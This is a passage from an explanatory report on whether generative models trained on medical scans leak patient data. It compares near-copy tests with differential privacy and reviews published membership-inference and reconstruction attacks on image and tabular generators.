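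The same method can also count as copying for one population but not for another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider a generator that picks a training point and adds a fixed amount of random blur. For any number of training points and any amount of blur, they construct a population so spread out that, with probability at least one third, at least a tenth of the output counts as copying. In a crowded population, the same blur could easily move a point into a region that many real people share, and none of the output need count as copying.

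### Estimating the copy rate

An auditor can estimate q(B) by generating more images. The difficulty is p(B), since the only evidence about the population is the training set, and a ball small enough to reveal copying often contains just one training image, x itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore measure a larger ball that contains enough training images to count, and scale the result down. This requires an assumption about how the distribution behaves at small scales, which they call *regularity*. A distribution is k-regular if, for any ε > 0, there is some share p_ε of the population such that, around every possible real image x,

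p(B(x, r)) / p(B(x, s)) ≈ (r/s)^k

whenever s < r and the larger ball holds at most p_ε of the population. B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x, and "≈" means within a factor of 1 + ε/3. The exponent k is usually the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways in which an image can vary and still belong to the collection. Suppose 400 of 100,000 X-rays are within distance 10 of Alice's, which is 0.4 per cent. If k = 2, the estimate for distance 1 is a hundred times smaller, or 0.004 per cent.

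For each training image, the algorithm finds the largest ball in which the estimated q is at least λ times the estimated p and the estimated p is at most γ. It then generates a fresh batch of images and reports the share that falls in any of these balls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for a regular distribution, this share is close to the true copy rate once the training set is large enough. The required size grows roughly in proportion to 1/p_ε.

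They tested the method on the half-moons dataset, a standard toy example with points scattered around two interlocking crescents. They drew 2,000 training points and chose 20 of them to copy. With probability ρ, the generator returned one of the 20 with a tiny displacement. Otherwise it returned a fresh real point with a much larger displacement, to imitate a badly fitted model. The table gives the median p-value over ten runs, where a small value is evidence of copying.

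| Test | Perfect model | ρ = 10% | ρ = 20% | ρ = 30% | ρ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Meehan and colleagues, 1 group | 0.541 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
| Meehan and colleagues, 5 groups | 0.113 | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| Meehan and colleagues, 10 groups | 0.090 | 0.814 | 0.294 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Meehan and colleagues, 20 groups | 0.035 | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

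The older test missed the models that copied 10 and 20 per cent of the time, however many groups it used. Using more groups improved detection at higher copying rates, but it also lowered the p-value for a perfect model to 0.035, which would be a false alarm at the 5 per cent level. The new method detected every model that copied and did not flag the perfect one.

However, the experiment favours the new method. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed the generator so that its bad fits would cancel out its copies in the older test. The data are also two-dimensional and smooth, which makes the scaling step easy. The method still relies heavily on that step, because they set γ at 1/4,000, and a ball that small should contain only half a training point on average. They calculated p-values by running the method on 1,000 new training sets drawn from the true distribution, which a hospital cannot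 do.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Theorem 6.1 of the same paper shows that even a better algorithm would need an assumption of this kind. For any detector that uses only the training set and the model, and for any number κ, there is a distribution for which the detector needs at least κ training images to estimate the copy rate reliably. The distributions in the proof are regular, but p_ε is about 1/κ, so the scaling rule begins to hold only at very small scales. If p_ε can be arbitrarily small, the detector may need arbitrarily many training images.

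The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the detector. The population contains 200,000 separate kinds of X-ray, each forming its own small circle in the space of images. Half the kinds are rare, each making up one in 300,000 X-rays, and the other half are twice as common. The hospital's training set has 100,000 X-rays, so many kinds appear in it exactly once. The model generates 12,500 of these kinds equally often, and together they make up 72 per cent of its output.

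If all 12,500 are of the rarer sort, the model overproduces each by a factor of about 17. If they are all of the more common sort, the factor is about 9. With λ = 13, the first model has a copy rate of at least 72 per cent and the second has a copy rate of zero. In both cases, the detector's input is 12,500 circles, each containing one training image and a great many generated ones, with no indication of which kinds are rare. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that any given evidence is equally likely in both cases, so any detector must often be wrong in one of them.

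A holdout set would help here, although the theorem does not include one. Among 100,000 held-out X-rays, about 4,200 would fall in the 12,500 circles in the first situation and about 8,300 in the second, so the auditor could tell the two apart. But each circle would contain less than one held-out image on average, so the auditor would learn roughly how much the model copies without learning whether it copied Alice.

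### Do collections of scans meet the condition?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a distribution is regular if its images fill a smooth, bounded surface of a single dimension k with a continuous density. They suggest that most data with such low-dimensional structure will qualify. It is doubtful that images share a single k. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class in six standard collections, including handwritten digits, clothing and photographs. The estimates varied widely between classes in every collection except the one of house numbers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites this as evidence that images lie on several separate surfaces of different dimensions. Brown and colleagues did not test scans, but scans of normal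 chests and scans of chests with a tumour and a pacemaker probably also vary in different numbers of ways.

An error in k matters because k is an exponent. If the auditor shrinks a ball to a tenth of its radius and k is wrong by 2, the estimate of p(B) is wrong by a factor of 100, much larger than a λ of 20. Bhattacharjee and colleagues estimate k starting from one arbitrarily chosen training image, so in a mixed collection the value of k could depend on whether that image shows a healthy patient or a rare disease.

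Rare cases pose a further problem even if k is the same everywhere. Suppose the collection includes 30 patients with an unusual disease, whose scans resemble one another and nobody else's. In the half-moons experiment, the algorithm scaled down from balls containing 400 training points. A ball that large around one of the 30 would consist mostly of patients without the disease, so the estimate would say little about how common such scans are. It would probably be too low within the tight group, and the auditor would accuse the model of copying when it was only representing the disease. For a patient who resembles nobody, the estimate could be too high, and looser copies of that patient's scan could escape notice. (Exact copies would still show up, because the estimated p(B) shrinks towards zero with the ball.)

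Regularity is plausible for common findings, where a large population contains patients who differ only slightly. It is least plausible for the patients most at risk, and a hospital cannot check it for them without many more scans like theirs. The theory also requires an impractical number of generated images, which grows with the square of the training set size. Ross and colleagues consider the method intractable for the billions of images used to train Stable Diffusion.

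Du and Li propose a measure that avoids estimating the population by comparing generators trained with and without each record. They train about 80 generators on random subsets of the data, so that each record is in roughly half of the subsets. For each record, they compare the distance to the nearest synthetic record when the generator was trained on it and when it was not, and they report the largest difference for any record. A tight cluster no longer causes a false alarm, because synthetic records appear there either way. Training about 80 models instead of one is manageable for tables but takes a lot of compute for image generators. Du and Li also concede that the measure fails for a generator that adds the same large constant to every training record, because the output is far from every real record, yet anyone who knows the constant can recover them all.

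## Why can a model with no near-copies still expose one person?

Du and Li compare generators trained with and without a record, and differential privacy (DP) is based on the same comparison. A search for near-copies does not make this comparison, because it examines one batch of pictures from one finished model. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) points out that DP requires only that the distribution over possible models be stable, and does not restrict the finished model.

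No search for near-copies can establish DP, as an example with two training programs shows. The first ignores its input and always returns the same generator, built earlier from public X-rays. The second returns that generator if Alice's X-ray is in the training set and a different one if it is not. If the hospital runs both on a set that includes Alice, they return identical generators, so every near-copy test gives both the same score. The first program satisfies DP with ε = 0, but anyone who knows how the second works can tell from its output whether Alice was in the set.

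Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, make this objection to the tests that companies run on synthetic tables. The tests never compare the result with and without a given person's data, and they evaluate a dataset regardless of how it was produced. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, add that customers now often have access to the generator and can request unlimited batches, including batches of a kind they choose.

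### One patient with a rare implant

Suppose the hospital trains a generator on 1,000 chest X-rays, one per patient, and Alice is the only patient with a certain rare implant. The generator draws the implant in about 0.1 per cent of its pictures, always in a new chest with different ribs and a different heart. None of these pictures is close to Alice's X-ray, so a search finds no near-copies.

The hospital releases 10,000 pictures. On average, ten show the implant, and the chance that none does is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Without Alice's X-ray, the generator would never have drawn the implant. Anyone who knows she has one can therefore find it in the pictures and conclude that the hospital trained on her X-ray.

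The example violates DP as badly as possible. Let S be the event that at least one of the 10,000 pictures shows the implant. Its probability is about 0.99995 with Alice in the training set and 0 without her, so DP would require

0.99995 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

No value of ε helps, because e^ε multiplies a probability of zero. The inequality holds only if δ is at least 0.99995, but for 1,000 patients δ should be far below 0.001.

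The pictures could reveal more than membership. If Alice's X-ray also shows a tumour, the generator may draw the tumour whenever it draws the implant, since it has no example of one without the other. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, contrast privacy with copyright. Copyright protects a particular expression, so it matters how closely an output resembles the original, whereas a leaked diagnosis violates privacy however the output expresses it. Searching for near-copies is therefore a better check for copyright than for medical privacy.

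*A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* treats a model as both private and fair if it reproduces a rare feature about as often as it appears in the training set, but in images of different people. It counts a privacy violation only when the feature appears together with the original patient's identity. The generator that exposes Alice meets this standard. The standard is reasonable if the aim is to represent patients with rare conditions, but it does not protect the only patient with a particular condition.

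### The same patient among others

Now suppose that ten other patients in the collection have the same implant, and that the generator still draws it about as often as it occurs in the training set. Then 10,000 pictures will contain about 110 implants if Alice's X-ray was in that set and about 100 if it wasn't. Chance typically moves such a count by about ten, so an attacker who counts 107 learns very little about whether her X-ray was used.

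The table shows how quickly other patients hide Alice. It assumes an attacker who starts with even odds that she is in the collection, knows both expected counts exactly, and guesses whichever answer makes the observed count more likely.

| Other patients with the implant | Expected count without Alice | Expected count with Alice | How often the attacker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | almost always |
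| 1 | 10 | 20 | 91% |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 69% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 57% |

A real attacker would do worse, because they would not know the expected counts so precisely and because a generator's output varies from one training run to the next. But the hospital did nothing to cause the improvement down the table. Every row uses the same training program and the same X-ray of Alice, and a search would find no near-copies in any of them. Only the distribution differs. A DP guarantee would apply equally to every row. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) gives the best accuracy an attacker can reach against ε-differentially private training as 1/(1 + e^−ε), which is 73 per cent at ε = 1, however few other patients have the implant.

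The protection that the ten others provide also depends on how many pictures the hospital releases. In a million pictures, the expected counts are 10,000 and 11,000, while chance moves the count by only about 100, so an attacker who knew the expected rates would almost always be right. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) argues that synthetic data can remain safer than the model however much of it the owner releases, despite the intuition that an attacker with enough samples could detect even the smallest shift in a distribution and reconstruct the generator from it. That argument concerns generators already trained with DP, so it would not apply to Alice's case.

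Relying on other patients is also risky because they may leave. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) reports that removing ten carefully chosen images from a classifier's training set raised the accuracy of membership inference against one particular remaining image from 66 per cent to 81 per cent. The researchers also chose ten images that had seemed safe and, for each, removed the 25 others that shielded it most. The attacker's average advantage over guessing rose from 2 percentage points to 14. If the ten patients with Alice's implant withdrew their consent, retraining the model without them to protect their privacy would expose Alice.

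Current generators may not reproduce a single implant as neatly as the example assumes. In the audit of planted features, no model guided by text, a diagnosis or a lung outline reproduced a feature that occurred in only one X-ray. Unguided models began to place the feature in new chests when about three training images contained it, but even with nine, it appeared in only one of 50,000 pictures. The closest match to the example came from a model guided by a rare diagnosis, with the feature planted in 20 X-rays. It drew the feature in 38 pictures, of which 22 were copies and 16 were blurry but not copies.

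A generator trained today would therefore probably drop Alice's implant. That would protect her in the folder of generated pictures, but the weights might still expose her. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) found that image classifiers can memorize a feature that occurs in a single training image, and that standard measures against overfitting do not prevent it. Hospitals also cannot count on generators staying poor at reproducing rare features, since many researchers are working to make them better at it.

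### Transformed copies and deleted copies

The implant example involves no intent to deceive, but a generator can also be built to hide training images from a near-copy search. Suppose it picks a training X-ray at random and outputs the photographic negative, changing every pixel value x to 1 − x. The result is far in pixel distance from every X-ray in the collection, yet anyone can reverse the change and recover all the patients' scans exactly.

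Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their definition. An image generator that applies a colour filter to its training images would not count as copying, because its output is far from the training data, although anyone comparing the two sets would see the copying at once. An auditor could add negatives and colour filters to the search, but a fixed scrambling of the pixels would evade that search too, and no finite list covers every reversible change. DP doesn't require such a list. The probability that the output, turned back into a positive, is Alice's X-ray is 1 in 1,000 with her scan in the training set and essentially zero without it, so the generator fails DP.

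No honest hospital would release photographic negatives of its images, so copies hidden by a transformation are mostly a logical possibility. But detectors often miss rotated copies, which are a milder version of the same problem.

Vyas and colleagues observe that a network whose weights encode the entire training set violates DP completely, even if it never outputs anything resembling that set. Their standard for copyright, *near access-freeness*, limits only outputs. For each prompt, the model may be at most 2^k times as likely to produce any given output as a model that never had access to the protected work. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that limiting each output in this way does not limit what a user can learn from many. For any k above zero, Cohen constructs a model that satisfies the standard when the comparison model outputs only random coin flips, yet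 a user who queries it enough times can reconstruct the whole training set with probability above 99 per cent. Alice's case is similar in that any one picture has a 99.9 per cent chance of showing no implant, but the folder as a whole exposes her.

A hospital might delete every generated picture that comes too close to a training image. Platzer and Reutterer warned against this practice because the gaps can reveal who was in the training set. Ganev and De Cristofaro illustrate the problem with points in two dimensions. They drew 100,000 synthetic datasets directly from the true distribution, without training any model on the private data, so the points could not have revealed anything about the private records. They then removed the points that were too similar to private ones. This left holes around the isolated records, a pattern they call "Swiss cheese", and anyone who plotted the remaining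 points could see where those people were.

Suppose a hospital takes a generator trained only on public X-rays and adds a filter that deletes any picture too close to an X-ray in its own collection. Say one in a million of the generator's pictures is that close to Alice's X-ray. If her X-ray is not in the collection, the chance that ten million pictures include none that close to hers is about 1 in 22,000. If it is in the collection, the filter deletes every such picture and the chance is 1. Ignoring δ, that ratio means ε is at least 10. Before the hospital added the filter to make the generator safer, ε was 0 because the generator did not use the hospital's collection.

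This threat is more limited for images than for simple tables. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that the holes are hard to find in many dimensions unless the attacker targets a particular record. An attacker who already has Alice's X-ray knows where to look, but X-rays can differ in so many ways that random images may almost never land near hers, and the hole would then show up only in an impractically large batch. Even so, a filter cannot provide a DP guarantee, and published attacks exploit the results of similarity checks in a related way.

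### The leave-one-out score

If the trouble with similarity tests is that they never ask what would have happened without Alice, one remedy is to measure it. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, define a *leave-one-out memorization score* for each training image xᵢ:

Mᵢ = log P(xᵢ | D) − log P(xᵢ | D without xᵢ)

Here P(xᵢ | D) is the probability density that the generator assigns to the image, averaged over many training runs on the set D. A score of 0 means including the image in the training set did not change its probability. A score of 10 means including it made the image about 22,000 times more likely. Alice's X-ray in the implant example would score extremely high, because a generator that had never seen the implant would assign almost no probability to an X-ray containing it.

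Training a separate model without each image would take far too much computation. Van den Burg and Williams therefore split the data into ten parts and trained one model without each part, then repeated this with new splits until they had 100 models. They used variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. With these models, the probability of a given image is fairly easy to estimate.

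Some of Van den Burg and Williams's results cast doubt on simpler ways of checking for memorization. The log-probability of one handwritten digit was about −178, a far outlier, when the model had trained without it, and −97, about average for that digit, when the model had trained with it. The model's error was no lower on training images than on others, which developers often take as evidence that a model has not memorized anything. On a collection of 162,770 photographs of faces, they found no strong relationship between an image's memorization score and a nearest-neighbour test, which compared how close the image was to generated pictures and to held-out real ones. The memorized images were not always odd, since more than half of the 5 per cent with the highest scores had ordinary probabilities once they were in the training set.

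DP limits this score because its guarantee covers the generated images as well as the weights. If training satisfies DP with δ = 0, adding an image to the training set can raise that image's probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so Mᵢ ≤ ε for every image. On CIFAR-10 the median score was 97 and the highest about 900, so even a weak guarantee of ε = 10 would have ruled out most of the scores van den Burg and Williams observed.

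The bound is looser for DP-SGD, which has a δ above zero, so the score can exceed ε. In the earlier example with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, including Alice could raise the chance of a near-copy of her X-ray from one in a billion to about one in ten million. A near-copy would remain very unlikely, but this hundredfold increase corresponds to a score of about 4.6. The probability of a single exact image is normally far smaller than any δ in use, so the inequality gives no useful limit on the score for that image.

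A low score does not imply DP, as van den Burg and Williams point out. The score measures what happens at xᵢ for one training set, whereas DP covers every outcome and every training set. The generator of negatives shows how much the score can miss. That generator never produces Alice's X-ray itself, with or without her in the training set, so the score detects no increase at that image.

Averaging over training runs hides other leaks. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* proves that an algorithm can satisfy an average limit on membership inference and yet not satisfy DP with δ = 0 for any finite ε. The algorithm in its example usually publishes few or no records, but occasionally publishes someone's record in full. Attackers do poorly on average, but anyone who finds Alice's record in the output knows she was in the data. A score from a single trained model would be even weaker evidence,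 because it would not show what the same program might have produced with different random choices.

Researchers still use this kind of comparison on medical images, sometimes in ways that make it look more like differential privacy (DP) than it is. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) train one model with access to a chosen image's class and another without it. They generate a large synthetic set from each model, estimate how dense each set is around the chosen image, and call the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities ε. In DP, ε is a limit on the worst case, which they approximate with an image from an under-represented class. Such an image is a sensible place to look for a leak, but removing access to a whole class changes more than one patient's record, and a small value at one image does not limit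 the value for anyone else.

### Near-copies that reveal nothing

Conversely, a model trained with DP can still produce a near-copy. The program that ignores the hospital's data and returns a generator built from public X-rays satisfies DP with ε = 0 for every patient in the hospital. Some of its pictures of healthy chests will still be close to X-rays in the hospital's collection. Dar and colleagues' detector raised similar false alarms for X-rays that their model had never trained on.

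Copyright law has long recognized such coincidences. Vyas and colleagues cite a US Supreme Court opinion in which two poets write identical poems without knowing of each other, and both poems count as original. DP similarly limits how much more likely a near-copy of Alice's X-ray becomes because the hospital included her, but it does not limit how likely the near-copy was to begin with.

Cohen's work on copyright extends this to a bound for a whole collection of N protected works. Let β be the chance that a user would accidentally copy a given work using a model trained without it. If the real model satisfies DP and each work influences only one training item, the chance of copying any of the works is at most about e^ε · β · N. For scans of 100,000 patients with ε = 1, the multiplier on β is about 270,000. If β is one in a billion, the chance that a generated picture is a near-copy of anyone's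 scan is at most about 3 in 10,000. But if healthy chests are so similar that β is one in 10,000, the bound is 27, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound also assumes one training item per patient, so Alice's protection would be considerably weaker if the collection held forty of her scans and counted each as a separate record.

How strongly a near-copy suggests a leak therefore depends on how much more likely it is with the patient in the training set than without. If a picture resembling an ordinary patient's X-ray turns up once in 1,000 samples when the hospital trains on that patient and once in 1,100 when it does not, seeing one is almost no evidence of a leak. A picture that shows Alice's implant, her old fracture and every wire in the same position would almost never appear without her in the training set, so it is close to proof. The similarity score may be identical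 in the two cases, so to tell them apart the hospital has to know how common such X-rays are in the population or retrain without the patient. The definition of Narcissus resiliency, a recent standard for reconstruction, includes a comparison of this kind.

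## What have attacks recovered from models and datasets that pass similarity tests?

Companies that sell synthetic data often use similarity tests to show customers that it is private. Ganev and De Cristofaro examined twelve such companies, nearly all of which claimed to comply with privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR. Five of the twelve did not offer differential privacy.

The companies mainly use three tests, which measure the share of synthetic records that exactly match a training record, the distance to the closest record (DCR), and the ratio of the distances to the closest and second-closest records. Each test compares the synthetic data with a holdout set, and the last two usually use only the 5th percentile. If a dataset passes all three, the provider can call it "truly anonymous" and share it along with the scores.

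A dataset can pass similarity tests and still leak badly. Ganev and De Cristofaro built one from almost exact copies of every outlier in the training set, plus many copies of a single harmless record. It passed all three tests because the harmless copies far outnumbered the outliers. An exact copy of the holdout set also passes, although publishing it would expose half of the private records.

### Recovering records through the test scores

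These examples were artificial, so Ganev and De Cristofaro also attacked data from five ordinary generators. They assumed the attacker is a customer who can request any number of synthetic datasets from one trained generator, add or remove rows, and see the scores of any dataset that passes. The attacker has no real data and doesn't know how the generator works.

Ganev and De Cristofaro's simpler attack, *DifferenceAttack*, is a form of membership inference. The attacker submits a synthetic dataset for scoring twice, once with Alice's record added. If the share of exact matches changes, her record was in the training set. The attack took less than a second and was right every time. They compared it with three earlier attacks that did not use the scores, using AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a training record above an outside one (0.5 is guessing). The earlier attacks had an AUC of 0.66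 or less in 12 of 15 tests, and some took more than 120 hours.

The second attack, *ReconSyn*, reconstructs whole records without starting from a target. It first collects generated records that exactly match training records, then uses the scores to correct near matches one value at a time. Ganev and De Cristofaro aimed it at outliers, who are probably most at risk. The table gives the range across the five generators.

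| Training data | Outliers recovered from generated records alone | Outliers recovered after correcting near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census records) | 0–44% | 78–95% |
| Census (a larger table) | 15–84% | 82–99% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% | 80–99% |

The MNIST result matters most for images. None of the generators produced a copy of an outlier, and the closest generated digit differed from a training digit in at least six pixels, so a search for exact copies would have found nothing. The attack still recovered most of the outliers exactly or to within one pixel.

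Most of this leak came from the scores. In the "Swiss cheese" example, the attack recovered 95 per cent of the outliers even though the synthetic data were points drawn straight from the true distribution. Training the generators with DP did not help, because the provider computed the scores from the raw records, bypassing that protection. On a small version of the Adult table, the attack still recovered more than 95 per cent of the outliers at ε = 0.1.

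How much of this applies to a hospital's images depends on what the hospital lets outsiders query. DifferenceAttack works on images of any size. If a hospital offers a service that reports the distance from a submitted image to the nearest training image, anyone with a patient's X-ray can submit it and see whether the distance is zero.

ReconSyn would be much harder to run on scans. On MNIST, it corrected at most 16 pixels, which Ganev and De Cristofaro describe as a quarter of the possible distance, so the digits apparently had only about 64 pixels, while a typical CT slice has more than 260,000. But their distance counted only the number of wrong pixels, and a measure that also reflected how wrong each pixel was would reveal more per query.

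A hospital that publishes one test result for one batch of images, as the Munich group did, leaks far less this way. When Ganev and De Cristofaro used only a single dataset and its scores, they recovered 8 to 17 per cent of the outliers in the small Adult table, and most of their guesses were wrong. They recovered none from the other datasets.

### Attacks that use only the data or the model

Hiding the scores does not make a dataset private. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) attacked synthetic tables that had passed the similarity tests, without using the scores. (Ganev is also an author of this study, so the two studies are not fully independent.) They used three older kinds of generator on three public tables and chose 100 unusual records for each of the nine combinations. For each record, they trained 1,000 generators on similar data, half with the record included,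 and trained a classifier to tell from a generator's output whether the record had been included.

In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed all the tests. But in most combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the records, and for some records it exceeded 0.8. In the combination with the most failures, 12 per cent of the datasets failed, but the attack worked just as well on those that passed. Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 training records in one combination, to check that the risk was not limited to people they had picked for being unusual. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

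They then tested two diffusion models for tables, training ten of each. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the DCR test. With access to the weights, the attacker could identify more than 20 per cent of the training records tested without wrongly flagging any of 200 records from outside the training set. With only the synthetic data, the attacker could identify more than 5 per cent for most datasets. Because only 200 outside records were tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent, but the attack would still be far better than guessing.

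Distance also failed as a rough measure of risk. If it worked, datasets further from their training records would be harder to attack, so distance and attack success would have a strong negative correlation. For the diffusion models, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. Ten models of each kind are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but Yao and colleagues also found no relationship across 100 records with an older generator.

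The most exposed record in the study resembles the example of Alice's implant. Only one person in the Adult table has "Holland-Netherlands" as a native country. Of the generators trained on this person's record, 92 per cent produced synthetic people from Holland-Netherlands, and those trained without it never did. These synthetic people were not the closest to the real person, so a distance test would not single them out.

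An attacker who knew to look for the value would achieve an AUC of 0.96. Yao and colleagues' attack, which had to learn this from examples, achieved 0.94, so even a good attack can slightly understate a leak.

This kind of leak happens easily with tables, because a generator can reproduce a rare category by picking it from a list. An image generator has to draw a rare feature, and current ones often leave it out. Evidence about leaks from image generators therefore has to come from attacks on them.

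### Membership inference on image generators

Researchers usually report the success of these attacks as the *true-positive rate* at a fixed *false-positive rate*. The true-positive rate is the share of training images correctly identified, and the false-positive rate is the share of other images wrongly identified as training images. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, random guessing would correctly identify 1 per cent of training images.

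This measure shows risks that average accuracy can miss. Suppose an attack identifies 6 per cent of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If half of the images tested are from the training set, the attack's overall accuracy is barely better than guessing, but about 86 per cent of the images it flags are training images.

*Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) tested four models on faces and medical images, and in the best cases identified every training image at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. Larger training sets made the attack harder. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues identified more than 70 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images used to train their models, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Their search for near-copies had found only 2.5 per cent of the dataset, so most of the exposed images would have passed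 that test.

The best attacks on diffusion models measure how well the model removes noise from an image, but some images are easier to restore than others. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective*, found that earlier attacks tended to mistake detailed training images for images from outside the training set, and plain outside images for training images. They corrected this by filtering out fine detail before measuring the error. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same problem with medical scans, and that an attack that accounts for it outperformed existing ones on several medical datasets.

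Lian and colleagues also attacked versions of Stable Diffusion that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on small collections of images. Fine-tuning is a natural choice for a hospital with too few scans to train a generator from scratch. When they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 photographs from Flickr, an attack that also used the captions identified 90 per cent of the photographs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With half as many training steps, the attack identified 64 per cent.

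Random cropping and flipping during training lowered the AUC of three attacks by only 1 to 6 percentage points in these experiments. A similar precaution reduced the near-copies that Dar and colleagues found in chest X-rays almost to the level of false alarms. The models and data differed, but the comparison suggests that a measure that removes near-copies may leave membership almost as easy to detect.

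Autoregressive generators, which build a picture token by token, can leak even more. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, 2025) attacked eleven public models trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs. Their attack compares the probabilities that a model assigns to an image's tokens with and without the correct label. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it identified 94.57 per cent of the training images for the largest model, VAR-d30, but only 3.05 per cent for the smallest model of the same design.

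| Generator | Training images | Training images identified at 1% false positives | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | over 70% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Diffusion model, Tiny-ImageNet | 50,000 | 33% | Lian and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Flickr photographs | 1,000 | 90% | Lian and colleagues |
| The same, with half the training steps | 1,000 | 64% | Lian and colleagues |
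| Most exposed diffusion model, ImageNet | over 1 million | 6.38% | Kowalczuk and colleagues |
| VAR-d30, autoregressive, ImageNet | over 1 million | 94.57% | Kowalczuk and colleagues |
| Smallest VAR model, ImageNet | over 1 million | 3.05% | Kowalczuk and colleagues |

The rows come from different attacks, so they do not rank the designs precisely. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared both kinds of model using the same simple attack. It did better than guessing on the autoregressive models but not on the diffusion models.

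They also tried to reconstruct training images. For each of the largest models, they chose 5,000 promising candidates, gave the model the first part of each candidate's tokens, and had it generate the rest. VAR-d30 completed 698 of them almost identically, and the same procedure never reproduced a held-out image. An outsider would need part of the original picture to do this, so the result is better evidence of memorization than of a practical attack on strangers. The 698 images are a tiny share of ImageNet, and a search for copies could easily miss them, even in a model where attacks can identify almost every training image as a member of the training set.

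Some attacks test whether a generator trained on a collection of images, rather than on a particular image. Kowalczuk and colleagues needed only four images from a suspected collection to show that VAR-d30 had trained on it, while comparable diffusion models required at least 200. A former patient with a few scans from one clinic could perhaps show that a generator had trained on the clinic's files, even if the patient could not prove that it used any particular scan.

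Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design, train one network to make pictures and another, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, compared GANs with diffusion models on MNIST. The attack AUC was 0.74 for the GAN and 0.75 for the diffusion model without DP, and 0.53 and 0.60 with DP at ε = 10. They conclude that GANs are inherently harder to attack under DP, but they used a different attack for each design, which may explain part of the gap. The attack on the GAN also relied on scores from the discriminator, which a hospital could leave out when releasing a GAN.

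### Large pre-trained models

Attacks have done much worse on the large models that companies train on images from the web. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found that existing attacks succeeded far less often in realistic tests, and warned against treating their results as evidence that a company had used somebody's images. Lian and colleagues tested versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion with 2,500 training images and 2,500 non-training images from the same distribution. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, their attacks identified between 0.2 and 1.8 per cent of the training images, which is close to guessing.

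Some earlier attacks appeared to succeed because the tests were flawed. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that took its training images from LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion, and its images from outside the training set from MS-COCO. The two collections differ in the objects they show and how their captions describe them, so an attack could appear to detect membership when it was only telling the collections apart. Similarly, if a hospital tests its own model with outside X-rays from a hospital that uses different scanners, a high score may only show that the scanners differ.

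The near-random results are for the web images in Stable Diffusion's original training set, so they offer little reassurance to patients whose scans a hospital has promised to protect. Each web image had only a small influence because the model trained on 160 million of them. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on 1,000 scans exposes those scans in the same way as the Flickr photographs, which the model trained on about 60 times each.

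### Why a failed attack is not a guarantee

A failed attack shows only that this attack did not work on the images tested. The best earlier attack on VAR-d30 identified 16.68 per cent of its training images, and Kowalczuk and colleagues identified 94.57 per cent from the same model. Lian and colleagues' filter raised the success of the simplest attack on the Flickr photographs from 17 to 68 per cent, with almost no extra computation. A hospital that had released either model because of the earlier figures could not have taken the weights back.

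Attacks on pre-trained models may not keep performing near chance. Qi and colleagues vary the caption instead of the image. They use a language model to reword an image's caption in many ways, generate pictures from the new captions, and measure how closely the best ones match the original image. A model trained on the image tends to produce something similar despite the rewording. Qi and colleagues report that this attack outperforms existing ones on pre-trained models, including some that use the model's internal signals, and that it also works on commercial generators that return only finished pictures. The commercial results are harder to verify because the companies do not publish their training sets.

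An attack can also fail on average and still succeed against a few people. Stable Diffusion looks almost perfectly safe in the tests on 2,500 training images, yet Carlini and colleagues recovered 94 images from it. If those 94 are spread at random among 160 million, a sample of 2,500 has about a 1 in 700 chance of including any of them. A test of that size would therefore almost always miss the people whose photographs the model can reproduce.

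### Removing the most exposed images

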